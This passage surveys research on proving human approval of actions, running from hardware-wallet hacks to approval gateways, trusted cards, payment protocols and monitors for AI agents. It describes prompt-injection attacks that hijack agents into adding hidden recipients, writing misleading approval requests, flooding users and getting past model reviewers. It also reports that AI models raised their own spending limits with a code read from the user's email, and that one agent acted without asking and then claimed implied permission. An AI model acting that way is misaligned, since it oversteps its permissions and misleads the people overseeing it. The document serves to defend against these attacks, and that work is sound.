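The setting also differed from Bybit's. Participants had no money at stake and were asked to judge a single screen. Zhou saw a readable page that looked right, and he had to choose to check a second, much smaller screen. The simulated wallet also ran in a browser, where real malware could have changed the explanation and the risk label.

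### Poor displays and unread displays

Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025) attributes the theft to the lack of a trusted display with clear signing, which Ledger sells. Rivas and colleagues, who are independent analysts, agree that the data was too hard to read, but also write that the signers trusted Safe's page and did not check carefully.

Zhou's account supports the view that people don't read displays. So do the banking experiments, in which many participants missed wrong digits that they could read. Qin and Duan surveyed 50 people before their main experiment, and 64 percent said they mainly trusted familiar wallets or brands, while 32 percent said they relied on the contract's data.

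The earlier theft from Radiant Capital is better evidence against the displays than the Bybit theft. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) describes Bybit as the latest in a series that included WazirX, which lost $230 million in July 2024, and Radiant, which lost $50 million that October. According to Four Pillars, Radiant's signers reviewed the transaction on Safe's page and simulated its effects, and both looked normal because malware controlled what their computers displayed. The call sent to their Ledgers handed control of Radiant's contracts to the thieves, but the Ledgers could not decode it.

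A careful signer could have detected the switch at Bybit even with a wallet that showed only a digest. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends computing the digest on a separate, secure computer and comparing it byte by byte with the one on the wallet. This is practical for an exchange that moves hundreds of millions of dollars, but elsewhere Trail of Bits calls such checks on several machines unrealistic for typical users, since each transaction would take several minutes.

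If a wallet usually shows undecoded data, its owner learns that looking at it is a waste of time, so Zhou's decision not to check his Ledger is weak evidence of what he would have done with a readable screen. But a readable screen might not have prevented the theft, since three people who expected a routine transfer could have approved a delegatecall to an unknown contract out of habit. The evidence that unreadable displays prevent useful checking is stronger than the evidence that readable ones make people check.

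Bybit could also have reduced what its signers had to check. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler cold wallet that can only transfer ether and tokens. It would need no operation field, and EIP-712 would be enough to show every transfer in readable form. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a system that relies less on displays. Independent signers approve a withdrawal based on the decoded effects of its exact bytes, and an operation like the one at Bybit must go through a separate approval process.

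## When a service can tell human approval from machine approval

Designers of card readers, phones and wallets often learned which combinations of screens, buttons and keys were unsafe only after someone had broken them. In 2015, Basin and colleagues asked which combinations could work at all when a person communicates with a server through a compromised computer, the host. They drew each arrangement as a graph of the person, the host, the server and a trusted device, with arrows showing which can send messages to which. The adversary can read and alter any message sent to or from the host, but no others. No arrow connects the person directly to the server.

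The trusted device can be a sheet of paper. In code voting, the election authority sends each voter a sheet with a secret code for every candidate, and she types the code for her choice into her computer. Malware on her computer can't link the code to a candidate, and it can't vote for anyone else because it doesn't have the other codes. But the sheet works only for messages printed in advance, so it suits ballots better than payments.

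If no arrow connects the person and the device in either direction, no protocol can protect messages between her and the server. To send a secret in her own words, she has to enter it into the device, and the device needs a route to the server. She can't encrypt in her head, so the host would read anything she typed there. If she only needs to prove that an order is hers, a device with a screen and no keys is enough:

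1. She types "pay 100 to Alice" into her laptop, which passes the order to the device.
2. The device displays the order with a code, which it computes from the order and a key that it shares with the bank.
3. She checks the order and types the code into the laptop.
4. The laptop sends the order and the code to the bank, which computes the code again and compares the two.

Basin and colleagues verified this protocol with Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols. The protocol works only if the laptop can't read the device's screen. Otherwise malware could send the device a payment to Mallory, read the code and send it to the bank. This can't happen in their model, because every link between the person and the device is both authentic and confidential.

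The graphs also cover messages from the server to the person, such as a report that she wants to read unaltered. In principle, a device with a keypad and no screen is enough for this. The server sends the text with a check code, and the laptop displays both. She types both into the device, along with a random number she makes up. The device sends the number to the laptop only if the code matches the text, so when her number appears there, she knows that the text is genuine. Typing in a report of 20,000 characters would take about 100 minutes at 200 characters a minute.

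### What counts as a secure approval

Breckenridge and colleagues adapted these graphs to AI agents in October 2026. In their model, an agent fully controls the host and tries to get a service, such as a bank, to accept an action that the person did not approve. The service is honest and executes exactly what the person approved. They call their goal an inalienable human-in-the-loop, or I-HITL, because the agent must not be able to remove the person from the decision.

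The links to the trusted device are no longer assumed to be secure. Each link is labeled insecure (ins), authentic (auth), confidential (conf) or secure (sec). The device and the service also start without a shared key.

An I-HITL protocol begins with enrolment, in which the service obtains a verification key $vk$. Each approval of a message $m$ then produces a proof $\pi$, which the service checks by computing $\text{Verify}(vk, m, \pi)$. The result is 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not. The protocol must have two properties:

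- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the protocol, nobody interferes and the person approves $m$, the service gets a valid proof for $m$.
- **Approval-binding:** no adversary can produce a valid proof for a message unless the person received a request for that message and approved it.

Completeness rules out a service that stays safe by rejecting everything. Approval-binding must hold against an adversary who can start any number of approvals and choose which requests the person accepts. For example, if the person approves a thousand payments to Alice, the adversary must still have no proof of approval for a payment to Mallory.

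No protocol can be both complete and approval-binding if every message passes through the host. To prove this, Breckenridge and colleagues have the host run a simulated copy of the person. The host gives the copy every message meant for her, and the copy answers yes. She starts with no secrets, so the copy can do everything she can. The service receives the same messages as in a real approval, so by completeness it must accept them. But the real person never sees a request, so the protocol is not approval-binding.

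This would be true even if she could compute signatures in her head, because the host could enrol its own key in her name. A password she already shares with the service helps only until she types it into the host. The proof applies to any approval prompt in a chat window or terminal that the agent controls.

### The channels a trusted device needs

Adding a trusted device helps only if it has suitable channels to both the person and the service. Let $H$ be the human, $T$ the trusted device and $S$ the service, and let $\ell_{TH}$ be the label of the channel from $T$ to $H$, and so on. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if

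$$\ell_{TH} \in \{\text{conf}, \text{sec}\} \quad \text{or} \quad \ell_{HT} \in \{\text{auth}, \text{sec}\}$$

and

$$\ell_{ST} \in \{\text{conf}, \text{sec}\} \quad \text{or} \quad \ell_{TS} \in \{\text{auth}, \text{sec}\}.$$

The device must either show the person something the host can't read or receive something from her that the host can't forge. Likewise, the service must either send the device something the host can't read or receive something from it that the host can't forge. If the first condition fails, the host can imitate the person to the device. If the second fails, the host can imitate the device, and the service will enrol the host's key.

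A wallet with a trusted screen and a button meets the condition on the person's side in the way Gobioff and colleagues described in 1996. It receives "pay 100 to Alice" through the laptop, displays it and signs it when the customer presses the button. The button's single bit authenticates the message only because the laptop can't change what the screen shows.

A device without a trusted button can use a secret code instead:

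1. The device receives "pay 100 to Alice" through the laptop, picks a random code, say 4821, and stores it with the order.
2. It shows the order and the code on a screen that the host can't read.
3. The customer reads the order and types 4821 into the laptop.
4. The laptop passes the code to the device, which finds the matching order and signs it.

If malware has submitted a payment to Mallory, the device shows that payment with a different code, say 7350. The malware doesn't have this code. It can show the customer a fake request to pay Alice with the code 1111, but the device has no order stored under 1111.

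Real devices need two precautions that this proof assumes. A four-digit code gives malware a 1 in 10,000 chance per guess, so the device must limit the number of attempts or use longer codes. It must also prevent malware from covering the payee's name while leaving the real code visible. The simplest use of Naor and Pinkas's transparency would not prevent this, because malware could change the text under the transparency without being able to read the code.

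An authentic display is not enough if the customer has to answer through the host. If malware can read the device's screen but can't alter it, it can submit a payment to Mallory, read 7350 from the screen and send it to the device before the customer can react. The customer sees the correct payment details but can't stop the payment. The Chinese bank's coloured digits failed in the same way.

The table shows which combinations of display and input meet the condition on the person's side.

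| Display | No trusted input | Trusted button | Trusted keypad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host can fake it and read it | no | no | yes |
| Host can fake it but not read it | yes | yes | yes |
| Host can read it but not fake it | no | yes | yes |
| Host can do neither | yes | yes | yes |

A trusted keypad works with any display because the customer can type the whole order on the keypad, as with the German Sm@rt TAN-plus reader.

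### People who want the agent to approve for them

Most devices rely on attestation, here a manufacturer's certificate, to show the service that a key came from a genuine device. Without the certificate, the service can't distinguish a wallet's key from one the agent has just made.

Attestation is enough if the owner is honest. But an owner who is tired of approving requests, or who wants to blame the agent for something she intends to do, may copy the key into software that the agent controls. According to Breckenridge and colleagues, earlier formal work, including *Modeling human errors in security protocols* (Basin, Radomirovic and Schmid, 2016), did not model people who delegate their approval in this way.

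Breckenridge and colleagues call a protocol weak I-HITL if it is secure only when the person is honest, and strong I-HITL if it stays secure even when the person wants to delegate to a machine. The strong version needs an encumbered key, which even its owner can't extract, and attestation that proves the key is encumbered. The same Ledger Nano X can provide either version. Its ordinary keys give only weak I-HITL because any software can rebuild them from the owner's recovery phrase, but a key that never leaves the chip can give strong I-HITL.

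With strong I-HITL, a person can still approve without looking, but she can't credibly claim later that the agent forged her approval. She could also build a machine to press the button. Breckenridge and colleagues exclude physical tricks like this, partly because she could hardly claim not to know about the machine. She could hand the device to a friend too, unless it checks her fingerprint or face for every approval.

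Other services may want the opposite kind of key. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) studies bribery in organisations that vote through blockchains, where encumbered keys can help people sell their votes. It describes a test that an account passes only if its owner could reveal the whole key, so a key suitable for strong I-HITL would fail.

### Which devices are good enough

Breckenridge and colleagues classified existing devices and their own phone app, Countersign:

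| Device | Honest person | Person who wants to delegate | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a token with a screen and keypad | yes | yes | needs dedicated hardware |
| Ledger Nano X, Flex or Stax with an encumbered key | yes | yes | needs a specially written app |
| Ledger Nano X with a recoverable key | yes | no | owner can copy the key |
| Security key without a screen | no | no | can't show what it signs |
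| Countersign | yes | yes | relies on the phone's operating system |
| World app | no | no | software can tap "approve" |
| Duo Mobile | no | no | service can't verify the key |
| App that generates six-digit codes | no | no | code fits any action |
| Code by text message or email | no | no | agent may read the code |

The results for Ledger wallets describe what the hardware could support, not what Ledger's current apps do.

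A bank's text message can expose a changed payment if malware controls only the laptop. Breckenridge and colleagues still don't count it as proof of human approval, because they consider only properties that the service can confirm, and a bank can't confirm that nobody else reads its customer's messages. In their experiments, most AI models sometimes used a code from the user's email to raise their own spending limit without permission.

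Proving that a user is human is not enough to show that she approved a particular action. In World's app, a user gets her credential through an iris scan, which shows that she is a unique person. She normally approves an action by tapping the screen, but software can imitate a tap. The proof also doesn't cover the description she read, which the agent may have written. A draft change to World's system would add a signed biometric check. Breckenridge and colleagues expect the system to provide strong I-HITL with this check and the app's optional attestation, for actions whose descriptions the service has registered.

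Duo Mobile, which many companies use for logins, can show an action and require a fingerprint. But the code that activates the app appears on the host, so an agent that reads it can enrol its own key. A service could still get strong protection on Android if it relied on Duo to make all the necessary checks, but it would have only Duo's assurance that the person approved, and no proof to show anyone else.

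Companies already sell approval systems that use security keys without screens. In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 and Yubico announced one that sends approval requests for risky agent actions over a separate channel. For the most sensitive actions, the approver also touches a YubiKey, which is one of these keys. IBM presents this touch as clear proof that a specific, verified person approved the action. As with a passkey, though, the signature shows that someone touched the key but not what they saw on the screen.

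Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a product from the company Proof in which the agent shows the user the action for review. A hardware-protected key then signs the approved terms. If the user sees the terms only in the agent's window, the product has the same weakness.

### Countersign

Countersign turns an ordinary Android phone or iPhone into the trusted device. Its core code is short, with about 150 lines for each phone system and 800 for the service. An approval works as follows:

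1. At enrolment, the phone's secure hardware generates a signing key that nobody can export.
2. The service checks the attestation, which shows that a genuine copy of the app holds this key. On Android, it also checks that the operating system is unmodified.
3. When the customer orders a payment on her laptop, the app displays "pay 100 to Alice". On Android, it blocks other apps from drawing over the message, and checks again at the moment of approval that nothing covers it. Apple's system doesn't let apps draw over one another.
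4. She approves with her fingerprint or face, and the key signs the exact text that the app displayed.

The app asks for a fingerprint or face scan because an agent that operates the phone through its accessibility functions can read the screen and imitate taps, but it can't imitate a sensor reading, which goes directly to secure hardware.

An agent that takes over the phone's operating system can defeat Countersign. The secure hardware can verify that the fingerprint matched, but not what was on the screen. Malware could therefore show the customer a payment to Alice while her fingerprint authorised one to Mallory. Android Protected Confirmation would have prevented this attack.

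Attestation only partly makes up for this. On Android, the service requests new evidence about the phone with every approval, but the phone checks its system only when it starts, so the service can miss an attack that has happened since the last restart. Apple's attestation contains no evidence about the operating system, so an attack at any time after enrolment can go unnoticed. On an iPhone, the service also has to rely on the app's claim that each signature requires a fingerprint or face, whereas Android's hardware attests to this. A-SIT Plus' *Warden Supreme*, the documentation for a library that checks such evidence, describes key attestation on iPhones as something developers have to emulate.

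The prototype has no way to recover a lost key. Since nobody can copy the key, the customer would have to enrol a new phone, and the service would need a safe way to recognise her. A reset code sent by email would let the agent enrol a phone of its own. The service also has to be outside the agent's control. To protect files on a laptop that the agent controls, someone would first have to isolate a small service on the laptop to guard the files.

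Kumaresan's *counter-sign* (2026) proposes a separate system with a similar name. The agent signs a statement of its planned action, and one or more people return signed approvals. By Breckenridge and colleagues' theorem, a service can rely on these signatures only if the signing devices have the necessary channels.

### What the theorem does not require of the person

The formal model represents the person as a simple program that receives one bit and a request for a message $m$, and approves $m$ if the bit is 1. The bit represents the person's whole decision, so approval-binding holds even for someone who approves every request without reading or understanding it.

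The message can also be any length, and the proof is the same for "pay 100 to Alice" as for a 20,000-character report. Breckenridge and colleagues leave the wording of requests to each application's designer. Kodathala and colleagues, who deal with that wording, assume that the person is honest but may not be paying attention.

The adversary can also cause harm by withholding an approval. Suppose the customer approves giving Bob access to her account, and a week later approves removing his access. The host can deliver the first approval and drop the second, so Bob keeps his access although both approvals are genuine. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so the service needs its own protection, such as access that expires unless she renews it.

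The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems, but according to Breckenridge and colleagues, it doesn't specify how to prove that the oversight took place. They suggest strong I-HITL as evidence, but add that it would show approval and not "due attention".

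## Approval screens for AI agents

Someone has to write the request that a person approves, even though a security proof can take that request as given. With AI agents, the writer is often the same agent that chose the action. If instructions hidden in an email or a web page have hijacked the agent, its description of the action may leave out the part that the user would refuse.

Most agents still rely on approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in production used some form of approval while the agent worked. They argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval covers exactly the action that follows. This extends the banks' rule of dynamic linking to every kind of action.

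### Three screens for one email

In their main example, a user asks her agent to email a weekly report to her boss. The hijacked agent prepares this email but adds a blind copy to an address that the attacker controls. What she sees depends on how the system asks for her approval:

| Screen | Who writes the text | How she answers | What she reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the agent's chat | the agent | types "yes" in the chat | the report is going to her boss |
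| Separate card written by the agent | the agent | confirms on her phone | the report is going to her boss |
| Card from trusted rendering | trusted code | confirms on her phone | the email has two recipients, with both addresses in the title |

When an AI agent asks for approval in a chat, it may be able to supply the "yes" itself. It can't press the button on a separate approval card on the user's phone, so that answer does come from the user, but the question can still be misleading if the agent wrote it. With trusted rendering, trusted code generates the card's text from the action itself, not from the agent's description. The card can still show the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted.

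Kodathala and colleagues showed the two cards to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's text and refused it when shown the trusted card. Everything in the agent's text was true, but it omitted the blind copy, so no reader could have found it there.

### From the agent's request to the signature

The design behind the third card is called Agent Step-Up, or ASU. It places a gateway, a program on a separate computer, between the agent and the things it can affect, such as mail servers, files and payment services. The gateway holds the credentials for these services, so the agent can't send the email without it:

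1. The agent sends the gateway a structured request that names a tool ("send email") and its arguments, such as the recipients, subject and body. It can add an explanation.
2. The gateway rewrites the request in one standard form, the canonical description $\Delta$. It puts email addresses in lower case, writes file paths out in full and rejects any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list. It leaves out the explanation. Then it computes the digest $h = H(\Delta)$.
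3. The gateway's policy decides whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask the user. If it has to ask, it stores $\Delta$ and gives the agent nothing but an identifier.
4. The gateway makes a card from $\Delta$ and shows it on a web page on the user's phone.
5. If she approves, her passkey signs a value $c$ that depends on the digest.
6. When the agent repeats its request with the identifier, the gateway marks the approval as used and carries out the stored description. If the agent has changed the arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses.

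The signed value is

$$c = H(\text{tag}, h, id, n, g),$$

where the tag names the protocol version, $id$ is the identifier of the approval and $n$ is a single-use number. The user can also tick "allow similar", which creates a standing permission, and $g$ is the digest of that permission. A standing permission never covers a new recipient, account or file. It leaves open only free text of limited length and an amount up to a cap, and it expires.

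An attacker who can't change the card after it is drawn may try to choose arguments that make it misleading. The gateway therefore lists every recipient, account and file path in the title. It makes invisible characters visible and shortens very long values with a warning, so that padding can't push the harmful part off the screen. It shows names that the agent chose only in a separate section, so that users can't mistake them for the gateway's labels. It also shows the type of each value, and automated tests check that two different actions never produce the same card.

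Common tools for building agents lack most of these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of them and could measure how firmly eight approval mechanisms tied the user's approval to a specific action. In four of the eight, someone with access to the paused task could change the action after the user had approved it. None of the ten tools produced a signed record that an outsider could check, and only one came with an approval card that revealed invisible characters.

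ASU's trusted computing base consists of the user's phone and the gateway, which has about 5,600 lines of code. It excludes the agent and the computer the agent runs on.

### What the proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin to prove that the gateway never carries out an action under an approval unless the user approved that action first, or a standing permission that covers it. The proof rests on three hypotheses. They removed each one in turn, and Tamarin found an attack every time:

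| Hypothesis | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The user decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation | The agent explains a payment of 500 to the attacker as "send 5 to alice", and she approves it |
| Only the owner of the phone can register a user's first passkey | The agent registers its own passkey for a user who has none and approves its own requests |
| The approval page shows the card that belongs to the value being signed | The page shows one card and has the phone sign the value for another |

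The proof that each approval works only once does not depend on any of these hypotheses. If the first or the third fails, the signature is still valid and still identifies the one exact action that the passkey signed, but it does not prove what the user read. If a hardware wallet drew the card itself, the third hypothesis would depend on trusting the wallet instead of a web page.

No device can enforce the first hypothesis, which is about how a person reads. Kodathala and colleagues therefore measured how much depends on it.

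### Results with simulated approvers

The approvers in these measurements were language models or programs with assumed habits, not people. The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent from its user's task. Kodathala and colleagues replayed 609 task-and-attack pairs through the gateway and had the agent describe each malicious action as the one the user wanted.

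One simulated approver compared what the screen showed with the task. With a card written by the agent, 54% of the attacks succeeded. With the trusted card, 3% did, all through actions that the policy allowed without approval. This is a best case, because the simulated approver compared the card with a perfect rendering of the correct action, which no person has in mind.

Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. The trusted card made no difference with this approver, and attacks still succeeded at a rate of 0.54. When Kodathala and colleagues removed the explanation from the card, the rate fell to 0.05. A designer who keeps the explanation for convenience is relying on users to treat the "untrusted" label as a reason to read the rest of the card.

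In a separate set of scripted attacks, swapping the arguments after approval and reusing an old approval always worked against approvals that were not tied to an action, but neither worked against ASU. An approver that read only the main fields, and sometimes missed differences in them, let through 20% of the AgentDojo attacks when the card showed only the payee and the amount, compared with 6% with the full card. Those two fields can't reveal an extra recipient or an altered message.

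Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from using the phone. When they put the trusted card on the agent's own computer, with no second device and no signature, they got the same result as with the phone in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed because of standing permissions. But the simulated attacker never interfered with the computer's screen, so the experiments' design guaranteed that the local card was reliable. An agent that controlled the whole host could fake the card. The phone also provides a signature that others can check later, which the experiments did not test.

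### A card in the browser's own frame

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) apply trusted rendering to agents that operate a web browser in *The Verifiable Action Card*. In this setting, both the agent and the web page are untrusted. A button labelled "Save draft" may submit a payment, and if the approval prompt takes its wording from the label, the user will see a request to save a draft.

The browser ignores the label. Instead, just before the agent clicks, trusted code reads the form's real destination, recipient and amount. It flags the action as high risk if either the recipient or the amount is missing from the user's original instruction. The approval card appears in the browser's own frame, where the web page can't draw, and "Deny" is the default. A malicious page could still change the recipient after the user approves, so the browser compares the outgoing request with the approved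 values and blocks it if they differ.

Comparing the action with the user's own words is a useful addition, because an ASU card shows the true recipient but relies on the user to remember whom she named. But the comparison is crude. If she writes "email Sarah" and the address comes from her contacts, the browser may warn her for no reason.

Irshad and colleagues tested 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks on five language models, in 293 trials. Attacks succeeded 78 percent of the time without any approval, 72 percent with a prompt based on the page's label, and never with the card. The agents completed 78 percent of the legitimate tasks with the card and 80 percent without approvals. A program again stood in for the human and refused every action that the card flagged as high risk. The software therefore flagged every attack that reached the card, but the trials didn't measure how many people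 would heed the flag.

The card runs on the same computer as the agent, so its trusted computing base includes the browser and the operating system. It produces no signature, so a service such as a bank gets no proof that anyone approved the action.

### Language models as approvers

Some products already let a language model decide in place of the user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Most either asked the user often or left the decision to a model that the user could barely see or control. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an automatic reviewer that was off by default. The Claude chatbot did not always ask the user before acting, even when the setting was "Needs approval". In one test, it created an email draft without asking and said afterwards that the user's prompt had implied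 permission.

Kodathala and colleagues measured how well such reviewers work. They gave 15 models from nine companies 23 malicious requests and 11 harmless ones that resembled them. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's own description, a trusted card with the agent's explanation, and a trusted card without it. With repetitions, the models made 6,120 decisions.

| What the model read | Malicious requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
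|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| Trusted card with the explanation | 98% | 16% |

Every model did better with the card. The best model caught 52 percent of the attacks when shown the agent's description, while the worst caught 90 percent when shown the card. For hidden recipients, false descriptions and padded text, the models went from catching none to catching all. A more capable model would not have closed this gap, because the agent's description was sometimes identical for malicious and harmless requests. The card helped least when the agent had replaced a value with a plausible alternative, but the models still refused 88 percent of these attacks.

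A flaw in the test caused 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless requests. To avoid real content, Kodathala and colleagues had filled the emails and uploads with strings such as "report placeholder". These strings appeared on the card but not in the agent's description, so the models refused because the agent seemed to be sending a placeholder instead of the report. Without those 88 refusals, the refusal rate for harmless requests would have been about 2 percent.

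The agent's explanation did not make the models' decisions worse. Removing it from the card changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model, so the models behaved like the approver that reads the card rather than the one that believes the agent.

The 98 percent figure applies to a fixed set of attacks, each using a single technique. An attacker who knows that a model will review the request can write the email's text for that model, and the card has to display the text. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which attackers got past such reviewers by adapting their methods. Breckenridge and colleagues also wanted to prove to a bank that a person had agreed, and a model's approval can't do that.

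### Too many requests

An agent that can ask as often as it likes doesn't need a misleading card. It can repeat a bad request until the user approves one by mistake. Suppose she overlooks the problem with probability $q$ each time. After $k$ requests, the chance that she has approved at least one is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

If a user overlooks one in five malicious requests, an attacker has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one approved in three attempts and a 99 percent chance in twenty. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the user reads the twentieth request as carefully as the first.

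ASU allows one open request per session and six calls a minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. Flooding a simulated approver that sometimes missed differences always succeeded without these limits, and still succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time with them. Kodathala and colleagues were able to test for such limits in seven agent-building tools and found none. In five of the seven, a single turn by the agent could open 20 requests.

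The number of honest requests matters too. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a user who becomes more likely to approve with each request in a session of ten tasks. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. Asking only about amounts and new payees lowered the rate to 31%, but most of the successful attacks then used actions that the gateway no longer asked about. The ranking of these policies depended on the assumed rate of user fatigue, which nobody has measured in people approving agents' requests. A policy with thresholds also needs a running total, or the agent can split one large payment into many small ones. ASU asks again after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes.

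Standing permissions such as "allow similar" reduce the number of requests but make a mistake on any one of them more serious. When a hijacked agent tried to send something to a new recipient, offering "allow similar" cut its success rate from 0.20 to zero against the approver that sometimes missed differences. Against a careless approver that often didn't read at all, the option raised the success rate from 0.30 to 0.70, because one approval also covered later actions.

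### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Payment companies are building both single approvals and standing permissions into a common standard. Google donated its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in April that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that will develop AP2 further.

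The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, gives the approval screen a role of its own, the Trusted Surface. It must run on ordinary deterministic code, with no language model involved. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

1. The agent fills a shopping cart, and the merchant signs its contents.
2. The agent prepares two documents, a Checkout Mandate for the purchase and a Payment Mandate for the money. Both contain the digest of the signed cart.
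3. The Trusted Surface displays them to the user and, if she agrees, has them signed.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and the digest before they complete the sale.

If the agent swaps the cart after step 3, the digest no longer matches. Kodathala and colleagues ran their binding attacks against AP2's reference software, and its checks rejected all of them. The sample approval card was weaker because it displays a name the merchant chose, while the mandate is tied to the merchant's identifier, so two different merchants can look the same to the user. Hardware wallets have a similar problem with names that come from outside the wallet.

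In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) list faithful display by the Trusted Surface as a requirement for each implementation, which the signatures can't guarantee. They catalogued 48 threats to AP2, rated eight as high and demonstrated all eight in a test system because they found no complete public deployment to study. Their main concern is what happens before anyone signs. For example, a user may ask for the cheapest flight, but false catalogue data leads the agent to choose a more expensive one. The Trusted Surface shows that flight and its price correctly, the user agrees, and every signature is valid. In a marketplace, the screen may also name only the marketplace and not the seller who supplies the goods.

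AP2 lets one company fill several or all of the roles. It also accepts mandates signed with a trusted agent provider's key instead of the user's. A merchant who receives such a mandate has only the provider's assurance that the user saw and approved the cart, much as a service that relies on Duo has only Duo's assurance.

Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol added purchases made while the user is away, such as tickets that sell out within minutes, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. The user first approves a set of limits on the Trusted Surface. The agent later signs the final mandates with its own key, and the merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase falls within those limits. The user doesn't have to approve each purchase, but she never sees the actual cart, so the agent can buy anything the limits allow. According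 to Kodathala and colleagues, a total budget holds only if the software that checks the mandates keeps track of earlier purchases.

### When every step looks harmless

A card can describe an action accurately and still omit what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. Several steps later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. A trusted card for this email would look fine, because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

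Hossain and colleagues therefore add a monitor that records what the agent does at every step, without relying on the agent's account. For each file $z'$ that the agent writes after reading $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the monitor keeps a set of ancestors $\mathcal{L}(z')$ that includes the ancestors of everything it read:

$$\mathcal{L}(z') \supseteq \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i).$$

The file report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices whatever the agent calls it. The approval screen shows the user her restriction word for word, the exact email, and a note that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. She can open the recorded steps behind that note. She has to judge whether the email violates her restriction, since the screen doesn't mark it as a violation.

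Unlike the tests of the other two cards, this one involved people. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same with the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same with the restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
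| Facts from the log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen the evidence is weak. The adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the plain log, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

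The second row comes closest to testing trusted rendering on people. Showing the exact arguments cut unsafe approvals by about a fifth, far less than the fall from 0.54 to 0.03 for the simulated approver. This is partly because two thirds of the unsafe requests were of the invoice kind, where the danger isn't visible in the arguments alone. Even with the best screen, people who knew their job was to review requests approved almost a quarter of the unsafe ones.

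The statements on that screen were correct because the experimenters had prepared them. In a separate test, the monitor found 107 of 120 violations by itself. When Hossain and colleagues let it block actions without asking anyone, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 5.0 percent of malicious runs, down from 43.3 percent. The agent also completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. The researchers suggest that the monitor should block the clear cases and refer cases to people when its evidence is incomplete.

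### Whether people notice a deceptive agent

Users don't normally expect half of an agent's requests to be malicious. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested people who had no reason to look for an attack. The 303 participants used an agent for everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, and the agent was compromised in every task. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether anything had seemed unusual.

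With only a general warning at the start, 8.6 percent of people answered yes or were unsure, and 2.7 percent could say what had gone wrong. The share who answered yes or were unsure rose to 20 percent with a reminder next to each of the agent's replies, and to 25 percent with an alert that interrupted people when the output was suspicious. Three quarters therefore missed the problem even with the interrupting alert. The comparison is less certain because the paper gives two sets of group sizes, either about 100 people for each kind of warning or 183, 60 and 60.

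The alert helped most where checking was easy. The share of people who noticed the attack rose from 9.8 to 50 percent when the agent answered a question from the web, but only from 9.3 to 15 percent when it handled their email. Technical professionals noticed slightly less than other participants. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more after seeing warnings, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system. A trusted card with a prominent risk note could have the same effect on someone who sees the note every day and never finds anything wrong.

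Watching an agent more closely has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people do eight tasks on manipulative websites themselves and supervise an agent on eight more. According to Hossain and colleagues, people were manipulated less when supervising, but their focus narrowed and they used more mental effort. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a detailed list of an agent's steps. A new display helped them find errors faster but also made them more confident when they were wrong.

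## Binding and sampling a long text

An approval card can show everything that matters about a payment on one screen. But if an AI agent hands over a 40-page report or a 2,000-line code change, the person has to approve the text itself, and trusted code can't shorten it without deciding which parts she doesn't need to see. She has to be sure she is reading the right text, and she may have time for only part of it.

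### Fixing the exact bytes

Binding a long text is as easy as binding a payment, because a SHA-256 digest has 32 bytes however long the text is. For a code change, the procedure could be:

1. The agent gives the change to a trusted viewer, a program that displays documents on a machine the agent doesn't control. The viewer keeps its own copy.
2. The viewer shows this copy to the programmer and computes the digest from the same bytes.
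3. If she approves, a device signs the digest.
4. The repository, which stores the shared program, accepts a change only if its digest matches the one she signed.

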